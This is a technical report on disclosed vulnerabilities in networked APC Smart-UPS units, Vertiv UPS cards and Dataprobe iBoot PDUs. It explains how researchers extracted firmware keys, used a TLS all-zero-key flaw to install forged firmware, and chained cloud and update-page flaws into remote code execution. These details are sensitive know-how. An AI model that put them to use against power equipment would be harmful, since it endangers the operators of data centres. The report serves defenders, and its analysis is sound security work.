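# Disclosed vulnerabilities in network-connected UPS units and power distribution units

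## What network-connected UPS units and power distribution units do

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps equipment running on battery power when mains power fails. In this report, a power distribution unit (PDU) is the strip of outlets inside a server rack. Many of these products now contain a small computer with a network port, so that staff can remotely read the load, receive alarms and switch equipment off and on. The port also exposes the units to attack. Since 2022, security firms have disclosed serious flaws in APC's Smart-UPS units, Dataprobe's iBoot PDU and the network cards for Vertiv's Liebert UPS units.

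A single UPS can power anything from a few servers to a building or a whole data center, according to *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices*, a notice that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the Department of Energy. The IT department, building operations, industrial maintenance or an outside monitoring contractor may be responsible for the unit.

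### From the mains to the server

Mains electricity is alternating current (AC), while a battery supplies direct current (DC), so every UPS has to convert between the two. A charger turns AC into DC to charge the battery, and an inverter turns the battery's DC back into AC for the load. The UPS feeds the rack PDU, and the PDU's outlets feed the power supply inside each server, which produces the low DC voltages that chips need. UPS designs differ mainly in what the inverter does while mains power is normal.

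In a line-interactive UPS, the mains feeds the load almost directly. *The Different Types of UPS Systems*, a white paper by Spitaels, Zhang and Lin from APC's parent company Schneider Electric, describes an inverter that stays connected to the output and runs in reverse to charge the battery. A transformer usually raises or lowers the voltage when the mains voltage drifts. When the mains fails, a transfer switch opens and the inverter starts supplying the load from the battery. The switch to battery takes almost 10 milliseconds, during which the capacitors in a server's power supply normally keep the server running. Line-interactive units dominate between 0.5 and 5 kVA (kilovolt-amperes, a measure of capacity close to kilowatts for most servers), which is enough for a small group of machines.

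A double-conversion UPS continuously converts all incoming power to DC and then back to AC. The battery connects on the DC side, so nothing has to switch when the mains fails, and the output is uninterrupted. Spitaels and colleagues call this the most popular type above 10 kVA. Converting the power twice wastes energy, so many of these units also offer a high-efficiency mode in which the mains flows through a bypass switch and the inverter waits in standby. In that mode, the transfer to battery takes almost 10 milliseconds. A site with double-conversion equipment may therefore be using either path on a given day.

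The possible effects of altered firmware (the stored software that runs a device's processors) depend partly on the UPS's circuit. In a double-conversion unit running normally, the firmware controls the inverter, which generates every cycle of the voltage that the servers receive. In a line-interactive unit, the mains largely sets the voltage until the battery takes over. In theory, someone who replaced the firmware would therefore have more constant influence over the double-conversion unit's output. This is an inference from the circuit diagrams and would need to be tested on a real unit under load.

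### What a rack PDU can switch

A basic PDU only distributes power. A metered one adds a display of the current, a monitored one adds a network connection for reading the figures remotely, and a switched one adds control of the outlets. Vertiv sells all four, and in its comparison table only the switched model can turn an outlet off (Vertiv, 2025). An intruder who took over the monitored model would have access to power readings and alarm settings but could not control the outlets.

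The labels vary in meaning between manufacturers. In Eaton's *PDU Product Families* and in Vertiv's range, "metered" means a local display, but the distributor Accu-Tech lists APC "metered" units that report their loads remotely. A network address may also cover more than one strip of outlets, since Vertiv lets customers chain up to 50 devices behind one address.

Each outlet is usually switched by a relay, in which a small current through a coil moves a contact in a circuit carrying a much larger current. (The reseller CDW describes one switched PDU's power control as a "remote controlled relay".) When an administrator clicks to turn off an outlet on the PDU's web page, the browser sends a request to a web server running on the PDU's own processor. The server checks that the request belongs to a logged-in session and that the account may control outlets. It then sends an instruction to the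 firmware that controls the outlets, which waits out any configured delay and changes the current in the relay's coil. The contact opens and the outlet loses power.

Everything between the browser and the relay contact is software, and little besides the login check distinguishes an administrator from an intruder. When the relay opens, the server it feeds loses power with no chance to save its work, unless the server has a second power supply plugged into a different PDU. The relay can only open or close, so it cannot raise or distort the voltage.

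### The ways in

A UPS usually connects to a network through a network management card, a small add-on computer that slots into the UPS and lets people monitor and control it over the network. Many units are sold without a network interface, according to *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers*, a report by Claroty, which sells industrial security products.

The card and the UPS's own controller are separate. Schneider Electric's *UPS Network Management Card 3 User Guide* (2024), which covers APC's current card, says that the reset button restarts the card without affecting the output power. Running a program on the card is therefore not the same as rewriting the firmware that drives the inverter. But the card can deliver firmware updates to the UPS and send it any command on the control menu. One command turns off the output without a shutdown delay, and the UPS then stays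 off until someone turns it on again. Others restart the UPS or put it to sleep for a set time, and some models let the user switch groups of outlets separately. A read-only account can open the same menus but cannot use the controls.

| Way in | What it reads | Can it change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Web page on the card | Load, battery, voltages, logs | Yes, from an account with control rights |
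| SNMP, a network monitoring protocol | Status and alarms | Yes with write access, no with read access |
| Modbus, an industrial control protocol | Measurements and settings | Yes, through writable registers |
| BACnet, a building automation protocol | UPS data for building systems | Schneider Electric describes it as a way to share data |
| Shutdown software on a server | Battery state and time remaining | Yes, where the UPS accepts its shutdown commands |
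| Built-in cloud connection | Status | Depends on what the maker's service offers |

It has been possible to switch off a UPS through SNMP, the Simple Network Management Protocol, for three decades. Case (1994), in *UPS MIB*, edited the standard list of values that a UPS should expose over the protocol, with contributors including engineers from American Power Conversion (now APC) and Liebert. The standard lets a manufacturer make the output voltage setting read-only, but not the value that triggers a shutdown, which a UPS must support at all three levels of compliance. Under the wording in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2012), setting that value turns off either the output or the whole UPS, immediately or after a delay that the sender chooses. Case's only statement on security is that "Security issues are not discussed in this memo."

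SNMP version 1 sends its community name, in effect a password, as plain text. Later versions added encryption and proper authentication. Schneider Electric still supports version 1 but advises customers who need encryption to disable it or make it read-only. The company ships the current card with SNMP, BACnet and the unencrypted web and command-line services switched off, and the card prompts for a new password at the first login. These defaults protect new installations but not cards set up differently years ago.

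A Modbus client reads or writes numbered registers. The plain form of the protocol has no login. APC's register map for Smart-UPS Ultra units of 5 to 20 kW marks measurements such as output current and battery charge as read-only. The writable registers include commands to turn outlets off and on, a command to enter bypass, and the conditions under which the UPS will turn off a group of outlets during a power cut. A change to those conditions might have no visible effect until the next power cut. These controls are documented features, and APC's *Software interface for Switched Outlet and UPS Management in Smart-UPS* (2013) explains to customers how to manage the outlets from their own programs.

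The output voltage is also writable, but only to values from a fixed list of standard voltages, which for single-phase units runs from 200 to 240 volts. An attacker would need altered firmware to set an arbitrary voltage or shape the waveform, and this limit matters when assessing claims about hardware damage. The map also has a register that records why the UPS last changed state, with separate codes for a button on the unit, a card in the slot and a network port, which could help an investigator after an unexplained shutdown. Whether a unit supports Modbus needs checking, because the map covers two models with the SRTL prefix, while Schneider Electric's card manual excludes SRTL units with built-in cards from Modbus support.

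Shutdown software runs on the servers themselves and is meant to avoid the abrupt loss of power described above. Price's *Uninterruptible Power Supply (UPS) Management Protocol* documents a common arrangement in which one program communicates with the UPS and a second polls the first, warns users and automates the decision to shut down. APC's equivalent, PowerChute, negotiates with the card, which calculates how long the slowest server needs to shut down. On a UPS without outlet groups, the card adds a fixed two minutes and any configured delay before the power goes off. Claroty notes that some manufacturers also connect their units to VMware vSphere, a platform for running virtual machines, so that the UPS can coordinate the shutdown of those machines. A compromised server might be able to shut down the UPS, and a false low-battery signal from a compromised card might in principle make healthy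 servers shut themselves down while the power is still on.

According to Armis (2022), another security vendor, Smart-UPS models with the SmartConnect feature automatically open an encrypted connection to Schneider Electric's cloud when they start up, and again whenever the link drops. A firewall that blocks only incoming traffic will not stop this connection, because the UPS initiates it. APC's register map has a status code for commands that arrive through the SmartConnect port, so the UPS can evidently act on commands received there. The code does not indicate whether a command came from the cloud or from a machine on the local network.

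### Terms used for disclosed flaws

A CVE is the public identifier of one disclosed flaw, made up of a year and a serial number. CISA separately keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. A flaw's absence from the catalog is weak evidence of safety, since many break-ins go unreported and a UPS rarely keeps records that would reveal one.

An authentication bypass lets someone use protected functions without valid credentials. In the outlet example, the request would reach the relay without passing the login check. Claroty describes one way this happens. A web server skips the login check if a certain word appears anywhere in a request's address, but uses a different test to choose which function to run, so a request that satisfies both tests can run a protected function without a login. The attacker can still do only what the product already allows. Remote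 code execution, the ability to run one's own program on a device over a network, removes that limit on the computer that has the flaw. Because the card and the UPS are separate, that computer may not be the one controlling the power.

A man-in-the-middle attacker can intercept or redirect a connection, such as the one between a UPS and its manufacturer's cloud. Getting into that position on the network can be harder than exploiting the flaw itself.

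Firmware signing lets a device check that an update came from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it since. The manufacturer signs the file with a secret key, and the device verifies the signature with a matching public key before installing anything. If even one character of the file changes, the check fails. A device that omits the check may install any correctly formatted file, whoever wrote it.

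The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, with "high" starting at 7.0 and "critical" at 9.0. Vendors and news reports usually quote the base score, which combines how easily an attacker can use the flaw with how badly it compromises the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system. Ease of attack depends on whether the flaw can be used over a network or only on site, and whether the attacker needs a login or a user's help. The base score doesn't account for what the unit powers, so a flaw in a UPS card gets the same score whether the unit feeds an office printer or a hall of servers. Organizations can adjust the score for their own circumstances. Version 4 of the system also added an optional safety rating, but it doesn't change the score.

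The Smart-UPS flaws show that a severity score can be a poor guide to physical effect. Armis reported two critical flaws in the encrypted cloud connection and a third, rated only high, that affects the software running the UPS itself because firmware updates lack a proper signature check. Claroty scores both Vertiv flaws 9.8, although one requires a login, which an attacker can get by exploiting the other first. Under CVSS 3.1, 9.8 is the score for a flaw that needs no login, and an otherwise identical flaw that needs an ordinary account scores 8.8.

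### What to ask of each case

The access an attacker needs to begin with is a better guide than the score. Anyone on the internet can exploit some flaws, while others require a foothold on the management network, a man-in-the-middle position or a working password. Published accounts sometimes combine two flaws or assume that the owner has exposed the device, and the hardest step then determines how difficult the whole attack is.

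An attacker might read measurements, change settings, reach the control menu, run a program on the card or install new firmware in the UPS. The attacker cannot control the power output of a monitored PDU unless it has a hidden circuit that nobody has described. On a switched PDU, the attacker can only turn the output on and off. On a UPS, control over the output depends on whether the attacker has only the manufacturer's commands or has replaced the firmware that drives the inverter.

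The remaining question is what the researchers actually tested, which needs the most careful reading because most of the published work comes from companies that sell protection for this equipment. Claroty writes that it was able to shut off connected devices through the Vertiv card, but the team did not have the budget for a UPS and ran the card from a laboratory power supply. It showed that it could change the card's password without logging in and then log in with the new one. A real UPS would very likely have cut the power on command, since switching off the output is an ordinary function of the product, but the experiment as described included neither a UPS nor a connected load.

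## TLStorm: forged firmware for APC Smart-UPS units

Unlike Claroty, Armis attacked a real UPS and made it give off smoke. Armis reported three flaws in APC's Smart-UPS range to Schneider Electric on October 31, 2021, and published them in March 2022 under the name TLStorm. The name refers to Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most internet connections and lets one computer check the identity of another.

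CVE-2022-0715, a weakness in how Smart-UPS units accept new firmware, affects almost the whole range. CVE-2022-22806 and CVE-2022-22805 are errors in the TLS connection to Schneider Electric's cloud, so they exist only in models with SmartConnect, the built-in cloud feature. An attacker could use the TLS errors to pose as the manufacturer, and the UPS would then install whatever firmware the attacker sent.

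### Encrypted updates without a signature

APC encrypted its firmware files but did not sign them. *TLStorm*, Armis' overview of the research, describes the encryption as symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts a file. Each UPS contains the key so that it can decrypt updates, and an attacker who has a unit can extract the key from it. APC used the same key for all units in a sub-brand. Before installing a file, the UPS also verified a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents.

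A checksum detects accidental changes to a file. Suppose it is the sum of all the bytes in the file. If a faulty cable changes one byte, the sum no longer matches and the UPS rejects the update. But someone who changes the file on purpose can recalculate the sum and write it into the file. More elaborate checksums have the same limitation if the calculation uses no secret.

Encrypting the firmware does not prevent forgery once an attacker has the shared key. In outline, the manufacturer encrypts the firmware and its checksum with that key and sends them to the UPS. The UPS decrypts the file, computes the checksum itself and installs the firmware if the two values match. An attacker who has extracted the key from one unit can write different firmware, compute its checksum and encrypt both with the same key. The UPS will install this firmware too, because the check shows only that the sender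 knew the key.

Had APC signed its updates, taking a unit apart would have yielded only the public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them.

Schneider Electric's *SEVD-2022-067-02* (2022), the security notice for all three flaws, describes the danger as arising "if a key is leaked and used to upload malicious firmware". The company had shipped the key to every customer, and a new one could have been extracted just as easily, so the problem was more than the failure to keep a secret that this wording suggests. The US National Vulnerability Database classifies the flaw more accurately, as insufficient verification of authenticity.

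The researchers found different encryption on Smart-UPS units with and without SmartConnect, so an attacker would have to repeat the key extraction for each group. Press accounts sometimes overstated how widely APC shared the key. iTnews' *Head over to the data centre and patch that UPS*, for example, reported that every device in the Smart-UPS range used the same one.

### How the researchers read the firmware

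In *A set of critical vulnerabilities in Smart-UPS devices*, their slides for the Black Hat Asia security conference, Sarel and Levy (2022) describe how the Armis team got past the encryption. The team began with a firmware file from APC's update tool. Its byte values were almost equally common, as expected of well-encrypted data, and the team tried but failed to guess the key by brute force.

They then opened a SmartConnect unit and found two processors. One handled the Ethernet port and had a debugging interface, which engineers use to inspect a chip during development. A read-protection feature blocked access to the flash memory, where the chip stores its firmware, but not to the working memory (RAM).

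A smaller model without SmartConnect used update files with the same structure, although APC had encrypted them differently. The team learned that this model decrypted an update 128 bytes at a time and held each block briefly in working memory. If the SmartConnect unit did the same, they could start an update, stop it while a decrypted block was in memory, copy that block and begin again.

The firmware was about 150 kilobytes long, so recovering it needed roughly 1,200 rounds. Each round took about five minutes and involved pressing buttons and disconnecting the battery, for a total of about 100 hours. The researchers automated the process with a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, which controlled the power, the buttons and the timing. The recovered code included the routine that decrypts updates.

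An attacker would have needed skill and patience, but no help from inside APC and no expensive equipment. The attacker also had to succeed only once for each product line, because all units in a line shared the same key.

### The network card and the Ripple20 flaws

Two years earlier, researchers had broken into Smart-UPS units over a network through the management card. The card's networking code comes from Treck, which supplies compact internet software for embedded devices. On June 16, 2020, Treck disclosed a group of flaws in that code known as Ripple20. Schneider Electric (2020) listed 15 of them in its second- and third-generation cards and 11 in its first-generation cards.

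JSOF, a security research firm, published a proof of concept that exploited one of these flaws, CVE-2020-11901, on a Smart-UPS with certain versions of the card's firmware. The flaw is in how Treck's code reads answers from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. In October 2020, JSOF sent Schneider Electric further analysis, and the company conceded that its first fix for this flaw was "only partially effective". The last corrected version, for first-generation cards, came out in June 2021, a year after the disclosure. For some discontinued products, the company offered only network precautions and advice to move to a newer card.

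APC also builds these cards into its rack PDUs, transfer switches, cooling units and environmental monitors, all of which had the same flaws. In a switched PDU, a program running on the embedded card could probably operate the outlets, though JSOF's demonstration used a UPS.

Because the card is separate from the UPS's main processor, a program on it can send ordinary commands but cannot time the inverter's switches. In principle, an intruder on the card could have gone further by sending forged firmware to the UPS, which would have accepted it because it did not check for a valid signature.

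SmartConnect offers no such separation. Its Ethernet port is built into the UPS, and the code that handles the cloud connection is part of the UPS's own firmware. An attacker who gets in through that connection is therefore already in the device that controls the power. Schneider Electric fixed Ripple20 with new software for the cards, but had to issue new firmware for the UPS itself to fix the TLS flaws.

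### The false server and the all-zero key

A SmartConnect unit begins its connection to Schneider Electric's cloud with a TLS handshake. The server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and both sides work out a shared secret from which they derive the encryption keys. To save time later, each side can store the secret with a session identifier. At the next connection, they can resume the session without the certificate, because only the genuine server should know the stored secret.

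APC used NanoSSL, a commercial TLS library from Mocana. According to its manual, developers should close the connection whenever the library reports an error. Armis found that APC's code ignored some of these errors and left the connection open, in a state that NanoSSL was not designed to handle.

The all-zero key (CVE-2022-22806) results from the order in which NanoSSL records a session. It saves the session's identifier during the handshake but generates the secret only after the handshake succeeds, and it does not clear the record after a failure. A failed handshake therefore leaves behind an identifier whose secret is all zeros. This would be harmless if APC's code then closed the connection, but the connection stays open, so a false server can ask to resume the half-finished session. The UPS then uses the zeros as the secret. Because the attacker knows this, both sides derive the same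 keys, and the UPS accepts the attacker's computer as the genuine cloud.

Schneider Electric classifies this as "capture-replay", a term for attacks that record a valid exchange and send it again. The label fits poorly because the attacker doesn't need to record anything from the real server.

A server that the UPS trusts can order a firmware upgrade. Because the UPS does not check firmware signatures, an attacker who impersonates that server can install their own firmware and so gain remote code execution. If the UPS had checked signatures, the attacker might still have read its data and sent some of the cloud's ordinary commands, but could not have installed their own program in this way.

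The overflow (CVE-2022-22805) also starts with an ignored error. TLS carries data in units called records, which a sender may split into fragments. The receiver reassembles the fragments in a block of memory. After the ignored error, the UPS can copy in more data than the block holds, overwriting neighboring memory. An attacker who chooses the excess data carefully may be able to make the processor run it as code. This happens before the UPS has checked who is at the other end. Turning a memory error into a reliable attack usually takes detailed knowledge of how the target arranges its memory. The attack that Armis describes step by step doesn't require that knowledge, because it uses the all-zero key and the UPS's own update function.

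Sources agree less on the severity of the flaws than on the technical details. Armis calls all three flaws critical on its web page, but its press release on PR Newswire describes the missing signature as high-severity. GCVE's *CVE-2022-0715* (2022), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists a score for the missing signature of 8.9 from CISA, which treats the attack as complex, and 9.1 from the National Vulnerability Database, which does not.

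### Who could use the internet route

Armis writes that an attacker could take over devices "via the Internet without any user interaction or signs of attack". It is true that nobody at the target has to click on anything, but the attacker first needs a man-in-the-middle position between the UPS and Schneider Electric's cloud. Because the UPS opens the connection itself, knowing only a company's internet address is not enough to impersonate the cloud server.

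In the scenario that Sarel and Levy present, the UPS looks up the address of APC's cloud in DNS and receives the address of the attacker's server instead. An attacker could arrange this by taking over the organization's DNS server or router, or by already being on the same local network. An internet provider, or a state with power over one, could also redirect the traffic. Capable groups have done such things to other targets, but the flaw alone does not let an attacker redirect traffic. The attacker must also act while the UPS is connecting, but someone who can redirect traffic can often interrupt it as well, forcing a new connection.

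An attacker with that position could use the altered UPS as a foothold inside a network that accepts no traffic from outside. Armis suggests that ransomware groups might use it this way.

The overflow's official severity score doesn't account for the attacker's need to get into the network path between two computers. GCVE's *CVE-2022-22805* (2022) rates the overflow 9.8 out of 10, assuming low attack complexity, but CVSS 3.1 counts that requirement as high complexity. Changing only the complexity rating lowers the score to 8.1.

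Without the TLS flaws, an attacker exploiting the missing signature needs another way to deliver forged firmware. Older units with a management card take updates over the local network, which requires a login to the card or control of it. Most models also accept updates from a USB drive, which normally requires someone in the room.

News coverage made the threat sound much broader. TechRepublic's *TLStorm exploits expose more than 20 million UPS units to takeover* referred to "over 20 million affected devices", but 20 million is APC's figure for units sold, in a product line that dates from 1990. Many of those units must be scrap by now, and many others have never had a network connection. Schneider Electric also lists older families, including those with the prefixes SU, SUA and SURT, whose firmware customers cannot replace with its upgrade tool, so forged firmware cannot be installed by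 that route either. The internet attack applies only to SmartConnect models, and the number of those cannot be determined from the sales total.

Armis estimates that almost 8 out of 10 companies are exposed, based on data from the customers it monitors. Barak Hadad, the company's head of research, told SC Media, more cautiously, that "over 50%" of clients used the devices. Both figures include any company that owns an affected UPS, whether or not an attacker could intercept its cloud connection. Companies that buy device monitoring may also own more networked equipment than most.

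### What altered firmware did on the bench

Most published attacks on UPS equipment only turn the unit off. To find out how much of the power conversion software controlled, the Armis team tested its altered firmware on an SMT1500RM2UC, a rack-mounted SmartConnect unit with a capacity of about 1.5 kVA.

When this model runs on battery, four electronic switches, called an H-bridge, send the battery's current in alternating directions through a transformer, which raises it to mains voltage. Firmware sets the timing of the switches and therefore the shape of the output. According to the company's technical paper, the researchers used this control to switch the output on and off, raise its voltage above the normal level and raise its frequency. The tests showed that, on at least one model, replaced firmware can produce voltages outside the fixed list in APC's control menu, which the circuit diagrams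 had left uncertain. This finding does not establish how a server's power supply would respond.

The SMT series is line-interactive, so an attacker's firmware could distort the output only while the unit ran on battery. The firmware could presumably switch the unit to battery itself, but the distortion would end when the battery ran down. Armis published no comparable test of a double-conversion unit, which would have no such time limit.

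The researchers' first idea for destroying the UPS was to make the H-bridge short-circuit the battery, but a hardware protection circuit prevented this. They then turned to the transformer, whose windings resist sudden changes in current. If the current's path breaks abruptly, the voltage across a winding jumps, and the altered firmware made this happen repeatedly. In Sarel and Levy's plots, the transformer voltage stays within about 25 volts of zero during normal operation, while the scale for the attack runs from −80 to 60 volts.

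The surges heated a capacitor on the battery side. The technical paper reports that it reached about 150°C and burst. Large capacitors of this kind are usually rated for 85 or 105°C, so failure at 150°C is unsurprising. The hardware protection had worked against a short circuit, but the firmware bypassed it by misusing a component that the circuit did not protect.

Sarel and Levy also estimate the current in each surge, at about 100,000 amps. They appear to have used the formula for an ideal capacitor, in which the current equals the capacitance multiplied by the rate at which the voltage changes. With their figures of 2,700 microfarads, 33 volts and one microsecond, it gives:

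I = C × ΔV/Δt = 0.0027 F × 33 V ÷ 0.000001 s = 89,100 A

The arithmetic is right to within rounding, but the result is almost certainly far too high. A real capacitor has internal resistance, and 10 milliohms would limit the current from a 33-volt step to 3,300 amps. The wiring also has inductance. Ten centimeters of wire adds roughly 100 nanohenries, enough for a current change of only 330 amps in a microsecond to produce the full 33 volts. A probe on the capacitor's terminals picks up both effects along with the voltage on the capacitor itself, so the measured jump is weak evidence of how much charge went in.

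The transformer also limits the current, because it can only push out about as much as its winding was carrying when the path broke. For a 1,000-watt load on a 24-volt battery, that would be around 40 amps on average, with higher peaks. Repeated surges of tens or hundreds of amps can still overheat a capacitor, and the burst component is better evidence of damage than the calculated current.

Armis writes that it could "remotely ignite" a Smart-UPS, and compares the result to an episode of the TV series *Mr. Robot* in which attackers blow up a building with APC units, but the damage it reports is to the UPS itself. Schneider Electric responds in its notice that its products meet safety standards such as UL 1778 and that its testing includes deliberately faulted components. Such tests are meant to show that a failed part does not endanger people, so a UPS could pass them and still be ruined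 by hostile firmware. A unit smoking on a bench is not enough to show whether a burst capacitor could start a fire outside the case, which would depend on the enclosure and what surrounds it.

### Schneider Electric's fixes

Schneider Electric released its first patches with the disclosure in March 2022, for SmartConnect units in the SMT and SMC series. The patches fixed both TLS flaws and provided what the company called a "partial remediation" for the missing signature. They made it harder to extract the code from a unit and stopped the UPS from accepting updates through the network management card. They did not add a signature, so an attacker who had the key and could reach another update port could still install a forged file.

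Because the remedy closed the card route, owners also lost a convenient way to install later security fixes until Schneider Electric restored it.

Patches for the rest of the range took longer. Schneider Electric corrected its notice within weeks because only SmartConnect models had a fix then. It released fixes for the remaining SmartConnect series in May 2022 and for some older models in June and July. The older SMT, SMC and SMX units had no fix until November. Meanwhile, the company added the SRTL, SRC, XU, XP and CSH2 series to the list of affected products and, after further investigation, found that the SURTD series was not affected. In August, it told owners of certain discontinued models that it would not release a fix and advised them to buy replacements.

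Signed firmware came even later. The *Smart-UPS SCL with SmartConnect Series Firmware Release Notes* (2024) date it to November 13, 2023 for two versions of a small UPS, slightly more than two years after Armis reported the flaw. The same release switched SmartConnect to a different TLS library, MbedTLS. This removes the leftover record that NanoSSL kept, though programmers can ignore errors from any library. APC explains in its notes for a similar update to the SMTL series that signing made it safe to re-enable updates through the card. That version also lets owners choose which ports may deliver firmware.

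As of November 2026, Schneider Electric's *How do I update my Smart-UPS firmware using the web interface* listed the newest firmware for 45 hardware versions that can use a network card. That firmware was signed for 31 of them and unsigned for the other 14.

| Series | Hardware versions with signed firmware | Hardware versions without |
|---|---|---|
| SCL | 2 | 0 |
| SMC | 0 | 1 |
| SMT | 7 | 5 |
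| SMTL | 3 | 0 |
| SMX | 2 | 3 |
| SRT | 6 | 4 |
| SRTL | 7 | 0 |
| SRYL | 1 | 0 |
| XP | 0 | 1 |
| XU | 3 | 0 |

The SMT1500RM2UC that Armis attacked can now run signed firmware, but several older SMT models cannot. Units that differ in this way may have nearly the same name, so an owner has to look up the hardware ID to tell them apart.

The restriction on updates through the card is the main protection for the 14 unsigned versions. Four of them turn these updates off, and seven make them depend on a setting. The other three allow them, although one of these is an intermediate version on the way to a later one that turns them off. Version 07.1, the newest file for the SMT series model with hardware ID 17, is still in the range that the 2022 notice lists as affected. The table counts hardware versions, not units in use, and a unit benefits only after someone has installed the file.

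Armis advises owners to patch, to change the card's default password, and to install a publicly trusted certificate on the card so that nobody on the network can intercept the new password. It also advises them to allow the UPS to communicate only with a few management computers and Schneider Electric's cloud. A list of permitted addresses would block a false server at an unfamiliar address, the scenario in Sarel and Levy's talk. It might not stop an attacker who controls the network path and can answer from a permitted address.

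### Signs of exploitation, and the same error in network switches

There is no public record of anyone using TLStorm in an attack. When CISA reviewed the missing firmware signature on May 29, 2026, it marked exploitation as "none" and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack. This is consistent with the conditions the attack requires, though an owner could easily miss altered firmware.

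Another public measure, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its estimate was 5.8% for the missing signature in September 2026 and 11.9% for the overflow in November, both higher than for over 90% of known flaws. These figures may well be too high for a typical owner, because they are based on general features of a flaw and not on who could intercept a particular UPS's cloud connection.

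Armis suspected that other manufacturers had misused NanoSSL in the same way as APC. It searched its database of customers' equipment, found dozens of products containing the library, and later in 2022 published five more flaws under the name TLStorm 2.0. These flaws let attackers run their own programs on several models of Aruba and Avaya network switches. As with the UPS, the main error was how manufacturers had connected the library to their own code.

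A switch directs traffic between the machines on a local network, and companies rely on switches to keep management equipment separate from ordinary computers. Armis warns that an intruder who controlled a switch could remove that separation. The intruder could also redirect the traffic of any UPS connected to the switch, and so gain the man-in-the-middle position that the SmartConnect attack requires. Armis does not describe an attack that combines the switch and UPS vulnerabilities, and it would work only where a vulnerable switch served an unpatched SmartConnect unit.

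## Flaws in the Dataprobe iBoot PDU and its cloud service

An attacker could begin an attack on the iBoot-PDU, a switched PDU from the US company Dataprobe, with an ordinary account on Dataprobe's cloud service, whereas exploiting the TLStorm flaws over the internet required intercepting the connection between a UPS and its manufacturer's cloud. Team82, Claroty's research group, found this weakness and six others, and CISA published all seven on September 20, 2022, in advisory ICSA-22-263-03.

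The iBoot-PDU is a small Linux computer that controls a row of relays. Its owner can switch the outlets from a web page, over SNMP, over telnet (an old, unencrypted way of typing commands on a remote machine) or through the iBoot Cloud Service portal. Team82 picked the product because almost a third of the exposed power equipment that the scanning company Censys counted in 2021 came from Dataprobe. The team wanted to run its own code first on units that anyone on the internet could reach, and then on units behind a firewall.

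The scores below come from CISA's *Dataprobe iBoot-PDU (Update A)* (2022).

| What an attacker gains | CVE | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs on the PDU | CVE-2022-3183 | A function passes unchecked input to the operating system | 9.8 |
| Running programs on the PDU | CVE-2022-3184 | A forgotten update page works without a login | 9.8 |
| Reaching other customers' PDUs | CVE-2022-3186 | The cloud service does not check who owns a device | 8.6 |
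| Reading data | CVE-2022-3185 | The PDU reveals sensitive information about itself | 5.3 |
| Reading data | CVE-2022-3187 | Some pages check for a database connection but not for a valid user | 5.3 |
| Reading data | CVE-2022-3188 | Anyone can download a history of users' recent actions | 5.3 |
| Sending requests from the PDU to other machines | CVE-2022-3189 | A page lets the sender choose where a request goes | 5.3 |

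The flaws scored 5.3 could help someone plan to cut power, though they cannot be used to cut it directly. Together, the outlet states and the history file show which outlets are on and which users have been operating the unit. CVE-2022-3189 might let an outsider probe machines that only the PDU can reach.

### The forgotten update page

Team82 had a copy of the firmware, so it could list every page on the PDU's web server and check which ones opened without a login. One that did was an old page for updating the PDU's web pages. Claroty assumes Dataprobe once used this page internally to test firmware.

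The page builds an address on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, from two values in the visitor's request. The first selects a version of Dataprobe's code, and the second is an access token, in effect a password to the company's private files. The page downloads whatever is at that address and replaces the PDU's existing web pages with it. It checks only that neither value is empty. This allows path traversal, an error that lets a visitor send a first value that alters the rest of the address, so that the page downloads the visitor's own GitHub files.

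The attack nearly failed because GitHub no longer accepted access tokens sent in this way and rejected every request that included one. Team82 got around this because the page did not check the content of the second value either. Team82 could then make the PDU download a web page that runs any command a visitor types, allowing remote code execution without a login.

The change at GitHub stopped the page from doing its original job, so Dataprobe could have deleted it without losing any functionality. An attacker needed an extracted key to forge Smart-UPS firmware but no key to exploit the iBoot page, and the PDU ran the files it downloaded without effectively checking who had written them.

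This attack works only if the PDU can reach GitHub. Blocking the unit's outgoing connections, or allowing them only to Dataprobe's servers, would stop the download. The download also replaces the normal web pages, so a careless intruder might break the management page and alert the owner. CISA describes the other flaw scored 9.8, CVE-2022-3183, in one sentence. In this kind of flaw, the operating system treats part of a visitor's input as a command, so an attacker might not need an outside download.

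### Why a firewall did not help

A typical company firewall blocks incoming connections. A router that shares one public address among many machines has much the same effect, because outsiders can't address any of them directly. Owners who wanted to control a PDU remotely used to set up port forwarding, a rule that passes certain incoming traffic to the unit, but port forwarding also lets strangers find the unit with an internet scan.

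Like a SmartConnect UPS, a PDU on the cloud service initiates the connection to the manufacturer's server, so the firewall lets it through. The PDU keeps the connection open, and when the owner clicks a button on the portal, the server sends the instruction over that connection. Dataprobe's *New iBoot Updates Revealed* advertises that customers can reach their units even if their network allows no inbound connections. Dataprobe's *iBoot G2S Manual*, for a related product, says that the service "Eliminates port-forwarding and security issues".

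The cloud service eliminates port forwarding, and a PDU that no longer shows up in internet scans is safer in that respect. But Dataprobe's server now controls access to the PDU instead of the owner's firewall, and in 2022 the server's access control was flawed.

The portal can switch outlets directly and display a PDU's own management page. To display the page, the server creates a temporary web address containing eight random characters. There are billions of possible combinations, too many to guess, but the server would give the address to anyone who sent it a device number and a valid cookie, the piece of data that shows a browser has logged in.

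Dataprobe numbered devices in the order customers registered them, so an attacker could try the numbers in sequence. The server checked that the cookie was valid but not that the cookie's account owned the device. Random device numbers would have slowed an attacker, but fixing the flaw required checking ownership on every request.

The attacker may not have needed to buy an iBoot. Claroty found that the cookie did not have to belong to an account with a linked device. In Dataprobe's *iBoot Cloud Beta Setup Guide*, written for an earlier product, opening an account is the first step and registering a device is the fourth. If anyone could sign up, the attacker needed only a free account. CISA scored the flaw 8.6 on the basis that the attacker needs no privileges. Counting the account as a low-level privilege would reduce the score to 7.7.

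More seriously, the score counts only the loss of confidential information. On its own, the ownership flaw let an attacker reach another customer's management page, where most functions still required a login to the PDU but the forgotten update page did not. An attacker who combined the two flaws could run programs on a PDU that had no open port and that no scan would find. Neither score reflects this combination, because CVSS rates each flaw separately.

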